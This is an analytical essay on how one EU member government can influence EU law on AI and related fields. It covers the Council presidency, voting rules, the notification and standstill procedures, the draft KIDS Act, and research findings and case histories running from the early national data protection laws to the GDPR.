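# How one national government can shape EU rules on AI by controlling the agenda

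## How an EU law is made and where one government can act

The European Union (EU) makes laws that bind its 27 member countries. One of these is the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for companies that build or use artificial intelligence and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and be built into many products). No government can pass such a law alone or, under the usual voting rule, block one alone. A single government can still have a large say through agenda control, which is power over what governments discuss, when they discuss it and which text they work from and decide on, as distinct from power over votes.

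A small country can control the EU's agenda, even though votes depend heavily on population. Cyprus, with about 0.2% of the EU's people, chaired most meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2026. During that time, Cypriot officials drew up agendas and redrafted bills for Germany and France to comment on. It is harder to establish whether holding this position changes the final law, partly because so many others also work on it.

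### From proposal to law

EU laws come in two main kinds. A regulation applies immediately in every member state (Gorwa, 2020, *The Regulatory Politics of Platform Content Governance*), while a directive requires each state to write the rule into its own law within a set time. The AI Act is a regulation, so any phrase that survives the negotiations binds firms in every member state, and national parliaments cannot reword it afterwards. Governments therefore have good reason to contest the wording while the law is being drafted.

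The procedure starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive. In nearly all fields, only the Commission may propose a law, though governments and the European Parliament can ask for one and often do. Before publishing a proposal, the Commission usually consults the public, hears outside experts and writes an assessment of likely costs and effects. A government that wants to shape the first text has to reach the Commission during these months. The published proposal then goes to the national parliaments and an advisory committee, after which two bodies work on it in parallel.

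The Council of the European Union, which votes on EU laws, consists of ministers from the 27 governments. (The similarly named European Council, where presidents and prime ministers meet, does not vote on laws.) National officials go through the bill article by article in a working party, ambassadors take up what the officials cannot settle, and ministers decide last. The country holding the Council presidency chairs nearly all of these meetings, and each member state holds the presidency in turn for six months.

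The treaties contain almost nothing about the presidency's powers. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, traces them to internal rules and to habits that developed over decades. The presidency decides whether, when and at what level the Council works on a bill, and how much meeting time the bill gets; political scientists call this scheduling power. It also has proposal-making power, the ability to shape the content of the law. It keeps the single negotiating text and redrafts it after each round as a compromise text, which is the basis for the next round. It meets governments one at a time, in talks known as "confessionals", and so learns what each cannot accept. It judges when there is enough agreement to call a vote. When enough governments can accept a compromise text, the Council adopts it as its general approach, its position for negotiating with Parliament.

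Meanwhile, the directly elected European Parliament prepares its own amendments in committee and votes on a position. Parliament and the Council have equal power in this procedure (Vaznonytė 2022, *Entrepreneurs of Compromise*), so a text that all 27 governments support can still change a great deal.

The presidency, Parliament and the Commission negotiate a compromise between the two positions in a closed meeting called a trilogue, where the presidency speaks for the whole Council. Trilogues were not part of the treaties' original design, but their use grew from under 10% of EU legislation in 2005 to about 75% in 2016, according to figures that Vaznonytė cites. The Council and Parliament must then formally approve any deal. If the negotiations fail, the treaties provide for a second reading and then a conciliation committee, which the institutions now seldom need.

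After the Commission proposes a law, the Council can change the proposal against the Commission's wishes only if all governments agree, and the Commission can withdraw it until the Council acts. A presidency that redrafts a bill heavily therefore needs either the Commission's consent or unanimous support from governments, which it will rarely get.

### How governments vote and how they block

Governments adopt about 80% of EU laws by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. The rule has two conditions, and a bill must meet both:

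- at least 55% of member states vote in favour, which means 15 of 27;
- those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population.

Any 13 governments can block a bill, however small their countries, because only 14 remain to vote in favour and 15 are needed. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population between them, because the supporters then cannot reach 65%. Germany, France and Italy together hold close to half of the EU's population, yet a bill passes if only those three vote against it and fails if Malta joins them.

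An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government that abstains because its coalition parties cannot agree on a position helps to block the bill whether or not it wants to.

The Council needs a larger majority to act on a text that comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief. Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version, European Union, 2016) then requires 72% of states, or 20 of 27, with the same 65% of the population. Digital laws almost always start from a Commission proposal, so the lower threshold will usually apply to AI laws.

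A group of governments too small to block a decision still has some bargaining power. According to EUmonitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority*, the group can ask to postpone the decision if it has at least 55% of the votes needed to block it. Measured by population, that is 55% of 35%, or a little over 19% of the EU's people.

Formal defeats are uncommon because the presidency decides when to hold a vote and has little reason to hold one it would lose. Blocking minorities mostly affect a law before the vote, by threatening to defeat it. If four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population object to a text, the chair has to rewrite it, offer one of them a concession, or wait.

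### How a national law can make the case for an EU law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article mentions artificial intelligence. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a common legal basis for EU economic law. It lets the EU bring national rules closer together when the purpose is a working internal market, in which goods, services, people and capital can move freely between member states.

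If one country requires an online service to test its product in a certain way and another requires a different test, a firm that serves both markets must meet both rules, and some firms will stay out of one of the markets. Article 114 allows the EU to remove this obstacle by replacing the two rules with one. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive on tobacco advertising and held that a difference between national laws is not enough on its own to justify an EU measure. The measure has to remove a real obstacle or a real distortion of competition. It may also prevent future obstacles, but only if these are likely to arise.

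National governments can therefore supply the legal grounds for an EU law by legislating, or by credibly preparing to. A current example is the EU KIDS Act, a draft regulation on protecting children online that the Commission presented on 17 September 2026. In May 2026, *Social Media Age Gating in the EU* (Galissaire and Gomez, 2026) had described how national plans differed. Some governments wanted outright bans, others wanted restrictions or parental consent, and the plans did not cover the same services. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page lists upholding the digital single market among the draft's aims, alongside protecting minors.

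The draft KIDS Act shows how much the legal basis can shape a law's content. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* (Dreyer) explains that protecting young people from harmful media was long a national matter in Europe because it meant judging films, programmes and other content, and cultural policy belongs to the member states. The KIDS Act instead deals almost entirely with the design of services, such as recommendation systems, default settings, contact functions and notifications. Because these features depend little on national taste, the Commission could rely on Article 114. The draft has more than 40 articles and covers online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots as well as social networks.

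The EU can legislate under Article 114 only when national laws differ, but it does not have to copy any of them. A government that legislates first may therefore give the Commission a reason to propose different rules that would replace that government's law.

### Notification and standstill

*Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) also requires a government that drafts rules for products or online services to send the text to the Commission while substantial changes are still possible, and then to wait before adopting it. The online services covered are those that a provider normally sells at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's individual request. A national rule aimed at chatbots on the internet would normally be covered.

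The wait, or standstill, normally lasts three months. The Commission passes the draft on to the other governments, which may comment on it, and the drafting government must take any comments into account as far as it can. The Commission or another government can also issue a "detailed opinion" objecting that the draft may obstruct free movement in the internal market. For online services, this extends the standstill to four months, and the drafting government must report what it will do about the objection. If the government later widens its draft or makes it stricter, it must notify again and the standstill starts over.

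National courts can refuse to apply a rule that a government failed to notify or adopted during the standstill. The Court of Justice held this in *CIA Security* (1996) and *Unilever* (2000), which the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* summarises. A company facing a fine under such a rule can therefore argue in its defence that the rule was not properly notified or was adopted too early. Gorwa found notification to be the most important institutional constraint on Germany's 2017 law on social media platforms.

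The Commission can also go further and block a national draft for 12 months because the EU has its own rules on the way. For products, an announced intention to legislate is enough under Article 6(3) of the directive. That article excludes rules on services, so the Commission can block a draft on online services only under Article 6(4), which requires a proposal it has already presented to Parliament and the Council. Accounts of this power often leave out that limit. Gorwa writes that the Commission can veto a draft when it has concrete plans to regulate the same area, and the Commission's own summary describes harmonisation work that "is to be undertaken or is already underway", but both descriptions are right only for products. The 12 months run from the day the Commission received the draft, and it must announce its finding within the first three. The block grows to 18 months if the Council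 adopts its first-reading position in the meantime, and ends early if the Commission withdraws its proposal or the EU adopts the law.

Governments can ask for an urgent exception, and for online services, protecting minors is one possible ground. But the circumstances must be serious and unforeseeable, which is hard to argue about social media in 2026.

On 29 October 2026, the Commission used the 12-month power to postpone Austria's draft law setting a minimum age of 14 for social media platforms with addictive or unhealthy features. Spain, Poland, Denmark and Slovenia are among the other countries affected, according to News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot vorerst auf Eis gelegt* (2026). Austria cannot bring its law into force before the end of July 2027 without risking legal action from the Commission. Greece avoided a postponement because it had already passed its rules. According to The New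 Indian Express' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* (2026), France will probably avoid one too, because it notified its law before the Commission made its proposal.

That explanation is incomplete. If Austria's 12 months end in late July 2027, the Commission must have received the Austrian draft in late July 2026, which was also before the proposal of 17 September. The three-month window seems to determine whether the block applies. The block cannot apply to a draft that the Commission receives more than three months before an EU proposal, and Austria's draft arrived about six weeks too late to avoid it. If France does avoid the block, this is probably why.

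A national law that escapes the block must still comply with existing EU law. The Commission has demanded changes to the French text, and in July it insisted that individual member states may not currently require platforms such as TikTok to check their users' ages (Meineck, 2026, *EU-Kommission bremst Macron*).

Politics also played a part in the October decision. According to The New Indian Express, the Commission feared that governments with their own age limits would be in no hurry to agree on a common one. Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary in charge, complained that Brussels was blocking national laws without having a finished European solution to offer. Both are probably right about the incentives, since a government whose draft law is frozen has more reason to want an EU text soon than one whose national law already works.

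### Five routes for a single government

A government can seed a rule at several stages. Seeding means putting an idea or a text into a negotiation whose result later binds others. Two of the five usual routes reach the European Commission before it has written anything. In one of them, the government appoints a national expert commission, whose report offers concepts that EU officials can use when they are looking for some. The report costs little, needs no votes and is exempt from the notification rule because it is not a draft law, but nobody is obliged to read it.

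Or the government can pass an early national law. This adds to the differences between national laws on which Article 114 depends, and gives the Commission a drafted text and perhaps some experience of how it works in practice. But the government then faces the notification and standstill requirements, and the EU rule may replace the national one on terms the government dislikes.

The other three routes open once a proposal exists. Chairing means holding the Council presidency and using its control over meeting time to push a bill forward or stall it. With 27 members, each country holds the presidency only once every thirteen and a half years, and the bill a government cares about may not be before the Council at that time. Drafting means supplying the text that others then amend. The presidency does this through its compromise texts, but any government can try it with a non-paper, an unofficial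 position paper that often contains proposed wording.

The last route is to form a coalition that threatens to block the law. This is open mainly to governments that can assemble at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population, so at least one large country usually has to take part. Such a coalition is better at getting provisions removed or softened than added, because its members may agree only on what they oppose.

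In practice, governments can combine these routes. A government that chairs the Council can also draft text, and a country with a national law to protect has a motive to join a blocking coalition.

### Four tests of influence

When an EU law resembles an earlier national law, the order of events is weak evidence that the national law produced it. Both texts may draw on a common source, such as a report by an international body or the work of the same group of academics. The Commission may have started on its text before the national parliament voted. Several countries may have had the same idea in the same year, in which case the dates can't show which one the EU followed. The influence of presidencies is hard to judge for a similar reason. Vaznonytė cites research finding that the Commission times its proposals for presidencies whose priorities are close to its own, so a law may match a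 presidency's priorities because of the Commission's timing.

Four tests help to separate influence from mere precedence.

1. Did the national text come first? If it did not, the claim fails. If it did, little follows yet.
2. Do documents show that the people who wrote the EU text used it? Citations in an impact assessment, minutes of meetings and borrowed wording all count. A politician's later boast counts for much less.
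3. Did its distinctive content survive into the law that the EU adopted? The feature has to be one that drafters would be unlikely to reach independently, such as an unusual category or an odd threshold. That both laws "protect users" is no evidence.
4. What would probably have happened without it? This calls for a guess, but the guess can be a disciplined one: were other governments, foreign laws or the Commission's own plans already pushing the same way?

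The KIDS Act shows how these tests work on a case that is still open. *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, three days before the Commission presented its draft, an age limit of 13 from its expert panel and one of 15 from France were in contention. The French parliament had agreed on its limit by late July, so France passes the test of order. The documents only suggest French influence. The panel met three times, and the European Commission records that national policy approaches were on the agenda in April and June. This shows that the Commission had national laws in view, but not that it took France's as a model.

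The draft's content offers some evidence of French influence. Article 6 bars anyone under 15 from opening an account alone but lets parents set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14. However, several drafters could easily arrive at 15 separately, and the Council and Parliament have yet to agree on the text.

The last test counts against any strong claim of French influence. Australia and the United Kingdom had already introduced bans, and LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* describes the EU proposal as following their example. Austria, Spain, Denmark and others were drafting national rules. The Commission would very probably have proposed an age limit if France had done nothing. It is less clear that the limit for an independent account would have been 15, and that number is the most France can plausibly claim credit for now.

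## What a Council presidency can and cannot do

For decades, most scholars thought that chairing the Council gave a government plenty of work and very little influence, because a presidency lasts six months, inherits most of its business, cannot propose a law and often loses weeks to a crisis. Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, disputed this view with cases drawn mainly from the six presidencies between 1999 and 2001. Political scientists have since tried to measure what a chair can do, and they have good evidence that chairs affect which laws the Council works on and when. The evidence that chairs affect the content of those laws is weaker and harder to interpret.

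### Setting, structuring and excluding

Tallberg distinguishes three ways in which a chair can shape the agenda. Agenda-setting means bringing in an issue that governments were not yet discussing. Finland did this in 1999, after years of groundwork, with its "Northern Dimension" initiative for the EU's external relations. It wrote the initiative into its work programme, put it on the agendas of several groups of ministers and organised a ministerial conference on it. Agenda-structuring means giving some issues more attention than others, for example by calling extra meetings. Agenda exclusion means keeping an issue away from a decision. A chair can drop the item or keep quiet about it. More subtly, it can present a proposal that the other governments will not accept, a technique Vaznonytė takes from Tallberg's work.

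*The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge, 2017) distinguishes the chair's control over the Council's time (scheduling power) from its control over the wording of the compromise (proposal-making power). Scheduling power covers most of what Tallberg calls structuring, and also includes keeping an issue off the agenda entirely or adding a new one. Häge separates the two powers because they rest on different rules and because other governments react to them very differently.

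### Where the two powers come from

Scheduling power rests partly on written rules. The Council's rules of procedure require each presidency to draw up a calendar and indicative agendas before its term begins. Meeting rooms and interpreters are scarce, so working party chairs request them months ahead and usually ask for more than the Council has. One official from the presidency country then allocates them, and an important criterion is whether a meeting serves the presidency's priorities.

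Any government, or the Commission, can formally request a Council meeting or add an item to its agenda. Häge argues that they gain little by doing so, because it disrupts the timetable and the chair can block an issue for six months at most. A government that dislikes Ireland's agenda in the second half of 2026 can wait for Lithuania to take over in January 2027.

Governments also regard this use of the chair as legitimate. Under the Council's handbook for presidencies, the chair must be neutral, but the order of business may reflect "the political priorities that the Presidency wishes to set for its semester". A chair may therefore openly favour some files over others.

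The presidency's power to make proposals has a weaker legal basis. No treaty article or rule of procedure gives it a special right to amend a Commission proposal. Governments let the chair draft compromises because someone has to, and because the chair knows the most after the confessionals, its private meetings with each government. If the chair includes a clause that suits its own country, the others cannot be sure whether it did so out of self-interest or to win another government's vote.

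The presidency is meant to be neutral. According to the Council's presidency handbook, the chair may not favour "either its own preferences or those of a particular member state", and the Council has kept this passage essentially unchanged since at least 1996. The country holding the presidency commonly sends one official to chair a meeting and another to speak for its government. But drafting a compromise inevitably involves political choices, according to the handbook. If a draft looks too biased, any other government can propose an alternative.

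When Germany held the Council presidency in 1994, it tried to make a last-minute change to a draft directive on industrial pollution that would have brought the draft closer to German standards. Häge reports in his 2019 review of the research that the other governments resisted fiercely, but parts of the German change ended up in the law.

### What twenty years of meeting calendars show

Häge's 2017 study tests whether scheduling power exists beyond the formal rules. He obtained lists of meetings on Council premises from 1995 to 2014, containing 78,959 entries. He picked out the working parties by hand, measured their meetings in half days and sorted them into 17 policy areas. Excluding August, when few meetings take place, the data cover 220 months and 40 presidencies. For each month, he calculated each area's share of total meeting time.

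He wanted to know how much of the movement in these percentages follows the change of chair. He first removed the slow trend from each area's figures, because the Council may come to spend more time on a subject over a decade whoever is in charge. He then modelled what remained as a sum:

attention in a given month = average + presidency effect + calendar-month effect + remainder

The calendar-month effect captures seasonal patterns, and the remainder captures events peculiar to one month. Häge measures how widely each of the three effects fluctuates (its variance) and reports the presidency's variance as a percentage of the total. If chairs only followed inherited schedules and reacted to events, that percentage would be close to zero.

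The presidency accounted for about 37% of the variation in meeting time in research, 29% in telecommunications, 29% in development policy and 28% in fisheries. The Council later handled the AI Act under telecommunications. Under a typical presidency, that area's share of meeting time was about 29% above or below its long-run average. The presidency accounted for at least a tenth of the variation in every other area except education, youth and culture, at 6%, and environment, at zero.

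Häge's likely explanation for the environment result is that a single working party handles all domestic environmental policy and by convention meets every week, so the chair can add or cut almost no meetings. Chairs may still influence environmental law. An earlier study by Andreas Warntjen, covering 1984 to 2003, found that the Council adopted a larger share of pending environmental proposals when the presidency was held by a government whose parties had stressed the environment in their election manifestos. Both findings can be true if the chair decides which proposals the working party discusses each week.

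Häge calls his analysis only a "hoop test", which a hypothesis must pass to survive but which proves little when it does. If changes of chair had explained nothing, that would have been strong evidence against the idea of scheduling power. A positive result is less conclusive because Häge could not measure what each presidency wanted. The published programmes differ too much in length, style and detail to compare over two decades. An outside event lasting for one presidency would therefore look the same in his data as a chair's deliberate choice. Many outside pressures are much shorter or longer than six months, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

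In a case study, Warntjen followed disputed proposals on health and safety at work through 12 Council presidencies. He found that presidencies scheduled more working-party meetings on the subject when they had made it a priority, and fewer when the country in the chair had low national standards.

### After the Lisbon Treaty

Much of this evidence comes from before the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009 and gave the European Council and the meetings of foreign ministers longer-serving chairs. Vaznonytė concludes that agenda-setting in Tallberg's narrow sense has almost disappeared since then. The rotating chair no longer runs the leaders' summits, and it has to fit its plans into an 18-month programme agreed with two other countries. It can still structure the agenda and exclude issues from it. The joint programmes constrain a chair less than they might, because three dissimilar countries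 write them in broad terms and they tend to be out of date by the end of the 18 months.

By one estimate, the agendas of presidencies since the Lisbon Treaty differ on average by about 30% in the weight they give to policy issues, and each presidency inherits the rest of its agenda. Attention to foreign and economic affairs stays fairly stable, while attention to subjects such as regional policy and civil liberties changes with the presidency.

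For her doctoral thesis, *Many Policies, Little Time* (2018), Vaznonytė coded the programmes of 40 presidencies from 1997 to 2017 by hand. In *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU* (2020), she found that the best predictor of their content was how much importance the government itself attached to an issue. A programme is only a statement of intent, however, and a government may not deliver what it promises.

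The newest study, *Brokering Deals in EU Trilogues* (Laloux, Delreux and Mercenier, 2026), compares the programme for Belgium's Council presidency with the deals Belgium reached. It covers the 158 bills that were pending when Belgium took the chair in January 2024. The AI Act is not among them because the study leaves out files that Spain had already closed in late 2023. Belgium reached a deal with Parliament on 47 of the 84 bills in its programme (56%) and on 11 of the other 74 (15%).

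The gap remained in a logistic regression that controlled for six other features of each bill, including its age, complexity and importance to the other institutions. The estimated advantage of a priority file was 6.7 times, which is best read as a ratio of odds (the chance of a deal divided by the chance of no deal). In percentage terms, Belgium was nearly four times as likely to close a priority file as a non-priority one.

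The result doesn't explain why Belgium chose those files, and Laloux and colleagues acknowledge that Belgian officials may have known which ones were close to agreement. They also report, to their surprise, that more disagreement in the Council made a deal more likely, but they measured disagreement by the number of Council meetings on a bill. The presidency decides how many meetings a bill gets and would naturally call more for a bill it was about to close. This finding may therefore be another sign of the presidency's power over scheduling.

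### What control of the draft could be worth

Control over wording is harder to study, but a simple model helps show what to look for. In 1978, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed an official who puts a single budget to a vote, with a fixed fallback if voters reject it. Their reasoning, known as the setter model, also applies to a chair who controls the only text under negotiation.

Suppose governments are negotiating how strict a law should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The existing rules are at 2. The chair wants 7, and the government with the deciding vote wants 5. Each government prefers outcomes closer to its own position.

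If the chair can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the deciding government has to compare that offer with the existing rules. The existing rules are three points from its preferred position of 5, so it will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far. The chair offers 7 and gets it, because the deciding government has no way to put 5 to a vote.

If governments can amend the text freely and decide by simple majority, the chair's draft does not affect the result. When the chair offers 7, another government proposes 6, which a majority prefers, and the amendments continue until the text reaches 5, where no further change can win a majority.

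A supermajority rule also weakens the chair by requiring it to win over more reluctant governments. Suppose the decisive government is now at 4. The existing rules are two points away from its position, so it will accept nothing above 6, even as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the EU, the decisive government is the most reluctant one that the chair still needs for a qualified majority. This will often be a large country that wants little change.

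The chair's power also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the existing rules were at 0, the government at 4 would accept anything up to 8, so the chair could get the 7 it wants. If the existing rules were already at 4, the chair could not move them. A deadline can therefore help a chair if missing it would leave governments with rules they dislike.

Council negotiations fall somewhere between free amendment and a final offer, because the chair writes the draft but other governments can propose changes to it. The chair probably comes closest to making a final offer at the end of a trilogue, when it brings back a text agreed with Parliament and any change could reopen the deal. Vaznonytė points out that the chair can then present the text as a hard-won compromise. It might also misrepresent what Parliament insisted on, though the Commission attends trilogues and could expose this.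 The model is therefore a reason to look for the chair's influence in the last stage of a negotiation.

### Whether chairs get better deals

Three studies looked for this influence in the same data, which cover 66 Commission proposals that were pending around 1999 and 2000, when the EU had 15 members. For each disputed issue, experts placed every government, the Commission and Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the final law's position on the same scale.

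*The Council Presidency in the European Union* (Thomson, 2008) found that outcomes were closer to the position of the country holding the presidency when a law was adopted than to the positions of other countries, after allowing for other influences on bargaining success. The effect was significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues, 2007) also found that the presidency brought bargaining power, but only in the final stages of decision-making. The gain did not depend on the country's voting power or on how much it cared about the issue.

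Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, objected to how both had used the scale. In one education proposal, the distance from 0 to 100 stood for the difference between no funding and €2.5 billion on one issue, and between the phrases "European Dimension of Education" and "European Education Area" on another. Comparing or averaging such distances makes little sense.

He therefore checked, for each government on each of 94 issues, whether the law was closer to that government's position than a bargaining model predicted. One of his models assumes hard bargaining and predicts either what the decisive government wants or no change. The other assumes compromise and predicts an average of all positions, weighted by each government's voting power and how much it cares about the issue. This average is Σ(s × v × p) / Σ(s × v), where s is the issue's importance to a government, v is its voting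 power and p is its position.

The estimates below are the chances that a government did better than the model predicted. The "final act" is the signing of the law.

| Model and Commission's stance | Not in the chair | In the chair at the final act |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining, no Commission support | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining, Commission support | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise, no Commission support | 28.2% | 43.7% |
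| Compromise, Commission support | 49.9% | 66.3% |

In both models, holding the presidency at the end of the legislative process helped a government nearly as much as having the Commission on its side. Holding it when the Commission published its proposal, or when the Council reached its first political agreement, gave no reliable advantage.

This pattern fits the idea of a final offer, but trilogues cannot fully explain it. Warntjen found a similar advantage for laws made under the consultation procedure, in which Parliament gives only an opinion and the Council does not need a deal with it. He suggests that the chair benefits from what it knows about the other governments and from time pressure near the end.

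The three studies use the same set of bills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. Häge also cites 2009 work by Javier Arregui and Robert Thomson suggesting that the chair's influence may have declined after ten countries joined the EU in 2004. His 2017 article describes the effects in this research as rather modest.

A more serious objection is that a presidency chooses when to close a file, and it will mainly close files it already likes. Suppose governments are converging on a text at 5 on a policy scale, and the chair, which wants 8, lets the bill wait. The next chair wants 5 and calls the vote. In the data, the law then matches what the presidency wanted, although neither presidency changed a word. Warntjen himself acknowledges that chairs may influence the timing of decisions rather than their outcomes.

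Studies of EU spending are less open to this objection. Deniz Aksoy found that countries received a larger share of the money when they held the presidency during budget negotiations, and annual budgets are due regardless of which country holds it. Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov found that countries used the presidency to direct more development aid to their former colonies. Häge finds it puzzling that the other governments allow this, since the gains are easy to see and they could overrule the presidency. But a presidency that can increase its country's share of the budget may not be able to rewrite the definitions in a technical regulation.

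### When the chair has a stake

Tallberg and the political scientist Mareike Kleine disagree about what happens when a government in the chair badly wants a particular result. Tallberg argues that governments give the chair powers so that it can solve shared problems, such as crowded agendas and talks that fail because nobody knows what the others would accept, but that the chair can then use the same powers for its own ends. His main examples are Germany in 1999, which steered a reform of farm spending towards its own position paper, and France in 2000, which presented its own views as compromises during talks on the Treaty of Nice.

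Kleine notes that EU governments often avoid outvoting one another even when they could, and instead make concessions to a government that faces strong pressure at home. Every government has a reason to exaggerate such pressure, so in her account the chair judges whether it is real. Other governments will trust that judgement only if the chair gains nothing from it. A chair that wants a concession for itself therefore has little authority on the issue where it would most like to use it. Kleine expects such a chair to keep the file off the agenda.

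Kleine's argument strengthens the objection to the bargaining studies. If chairs with unusual demands put their files aside, those files are missing from the sample of laws adopted during their presidencies, and the remaining cases make chairs look successful. Häge regards the two theories as complementary. In his view, Kleine's explains well why the chair brokers compromises and calls votes, but does little to explain why it also manages the agenda and represents the Council.

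A government holding the presidency can also give up its own position. Germany did so in 2007, when it dropped its accommodating line on Russia to build a common EU position that more critical eastern members could support. *The Presidency Effect* argues that such changes of position can decide the outcome when the government in the chair starts in the minority.

Britain held the presidency in the second half of 1992 and had serious reservations about the working time directive, a law limiting working hours. It stalled the negotiations and made no real attempt to use the chair to rewrite the text. Portugal, which was also in the minority, had chaired just before, and the bill made no headway under either country. The Council adopted the directive in 1993, after Britain's term had ended. The episode fits Kleine's theory well and shows how little delay achieves if a chair's opponents are still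 in the majority when its six months end.

Germany gained more from delay in 1999. The previous presidency had reached an informal agreement on the end-of-life vehicles directive, which deals with scrapped cars. When Germany took over the presidency, it went back on the agreement, postponed formal adoption to the end of its term, and used those months to persuade other governments to join a new blocking minority. Kleine's theory can explain why Germany delayed the directive, but the delay also helped Germany pursue a different text, as Tallberg would expect.

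Both cases involved large countries, fierce disagreement and heavy lobbying, and Häge doubts they are typical of everyday Council business. A small country could postpone a bill for six months, as Germany did, but it would bring far fewer votes to a coalition that could block it afterwards.

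## Data protection: from early national laws to the GDPR

Data protection law limits what governments and companies may do with information about identifiable people. Several countries had such laws almost two decades or more before the EU adopted its 1995 directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later replaced. It is hard to say how much of the two EU laws came from those countries, and whether the influence came from their governments or their regulators.

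### From Hesse to Convention 108

Around 1970, public agencies and large companies such as banks began to keep personal records on computers. The West German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970. According to Bignami's *Transgovernmental Networks vs. Democracy* (2005), Sweden followed in 1973, West Germany's federal parliament in 1977 and France in 1978. The French law came after *Le Monde* revealed that the government planned to give every citizen a single identification number for all state databases, which would have let officials link a person's records.

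These were national laws, but data increasingly crossed borders. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature. The convention sets general standards for storing, using and transferring electronic personal data, and binds only the countries that ratify it. It also lets a country object to sending data to countries whose rules do not give equivalent protection.

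The European Commission urged members of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, to ratify the convention, and warned that it might otherwise propose a law of its own. Eight years later, only six of the twelve members had ratified it, according to the *10e rapport d'activité 1989* (1990), the annual report of CNIL, the French data protection authority. Belgium, Italy, Greece, Spain and Portugal still had no data protection law.

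### The threat to stop data

The political scientist Abraham Newman argues that national data protection authorities used this gap to bring about an EU law. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) summarises his account, and *EU politics and the making of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jančiūtė, 2018) gives a similar one.

The early laws had created independent authorities, some of which could stop a company from sending personal data abroad. By the late 1980s, companies could avoid strict rules by processing data in a country that had none. When the authorities stopped transfers to such countries, or threatened to, they endangered two projects that governments valued: the single market, planned for 1993, and the Schengen agreement to abolish border checks, which relied on a shared police database. The Commission had been reluctant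 to legislate, but a common law now looked like the way to keep data moving.

Newman's argument does not depend on many transfers having been blocked, because a company that expects a refusal has much the same reason to want a common European law as one that has been refused.

The best-known case began in June 1989, when Fiat's French subsidiary notified CNIL of a database on its senior managers. To follow their careers internationally, Fiat planned to send the records to its headquarters in Turin, with reference codes in place of names. CNIL objected because Italy had no general data protection law and had not ratified Convention 108, although it did not consider the data particularly sensitive.

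A private company in France normally only had to declare its processing to CNIL, which then issued a receipt, but Article 24 of the 1978 law allowed CNIL to demand prior authorisation for transfers abroad. On 11 July 1989, CNIL withheld the receipt until Fiat in Turin signed a contract with the French subsidiary, promising to apply both Convention 108 and French law to the data. Fiat also had to tell the managers that their records would go to Turin and that they could see and correct them. If Fiat refused, it would need authorisation for the transfer. CNIL believed that the managers could sue if Fiat broke the contract, even though they were not parties to it. Fiat produced the contract, and CNIL issued the receipt at once.

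CNIL therefore delayed the transfer but did not ban it. The case is good evidence that a regulator could delay a multinational's data transfers. It also slightly weakens Newman's argument, because Fiat solved its problem with a private contract and did not need a European law.

Another case from 1989 connects the regulators more directly to governments. In September, CNIL considered whether a French cancer institute could join Eurocode, a network for exchanging clinical trial data through a computer centre in Belgium. CNIL agreed once the network promised to change its software so that French patients would appear only under short codes, with the key kept in France. It then asked the French government to raise Belgium's lack of a data protection law with the Belgian government.

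The Schengen database was to hold records from France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on suspects, missing people and unwanted foreigners. In March 1989, regulators from the countries concerned jointly demanded that every participant have an independent data protection authority and treat Convention 108 as a binding minimum. CNIL, the French regulator, reports that the draft treaty took account of their comments, with some differences. This is CNIL's own account of its success, but the demands were on record before the draft.

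In August 1989, data protection commissioners from the Community's member states met in Berlin and called on governments to ratify the convention. They also wanted an independent supervisor at European level. CNIL was to pass their resolution to the heads of the Commission, the Council and Parliament. The Commission proposed a directive in September 1990.

### Other explanations for the 1995 directive

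Bignami, who obtained the Council's records of the negotiations, doubts that trade in data drove the directive. Her literature search found only three blocked transfers in the history of data protection. One was Fiat's. In the other two, the Swedish authority refused to let data go to Britain, once for making plastic health cards and once for a catalogue. Her source for both Swedish cases dates from 1980. National officials in the Council rarely worried that different privacy laws would obstruct commerce, and some governments questioned whether the directive belonged under the treaty's single-market article. In her view, governments agreed that every country needed some privacy law, but did not agree that the laws had to match.

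Her records begin with the Commission's proposal, while Newman's account is largely about why the Commission made it. Her count also leaves out Eurocode, where the regulator imposed conditions rather than refusing. But only three cases are known, and all concerned countries with no data protection law. Regulators could therefore credibly threaten to cut off data transfers to a country without a law, but there is much less evidence that they could have cut off transfers to one whose law was merely weaker.

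Some scholars explain European privacy law by culture. One theory is that fascist and totalitarian rule taught Europeans to protect their privacy, and the legal scholar James Whitman points to older French and German ideas of dignity and honour. Rossi objects that cultural theories cannot explain why policy changes when it does. The theory about fascism also fits the facts poorly. In 1989, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece had no data protection law, although all four had lived under dictatorships. The first country to pass a national law was Sweden, which had not.

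The simplest rival explanation is that the Commission carried out its 1981 threat to propose legislation. Bignami notes that the Commission's case for a directive rested heavily on the failure of several countries to ratify Convention 108. This explanation is compatible with a weaker version of Newman's argument, in which the regulators made an existing plan urgent.

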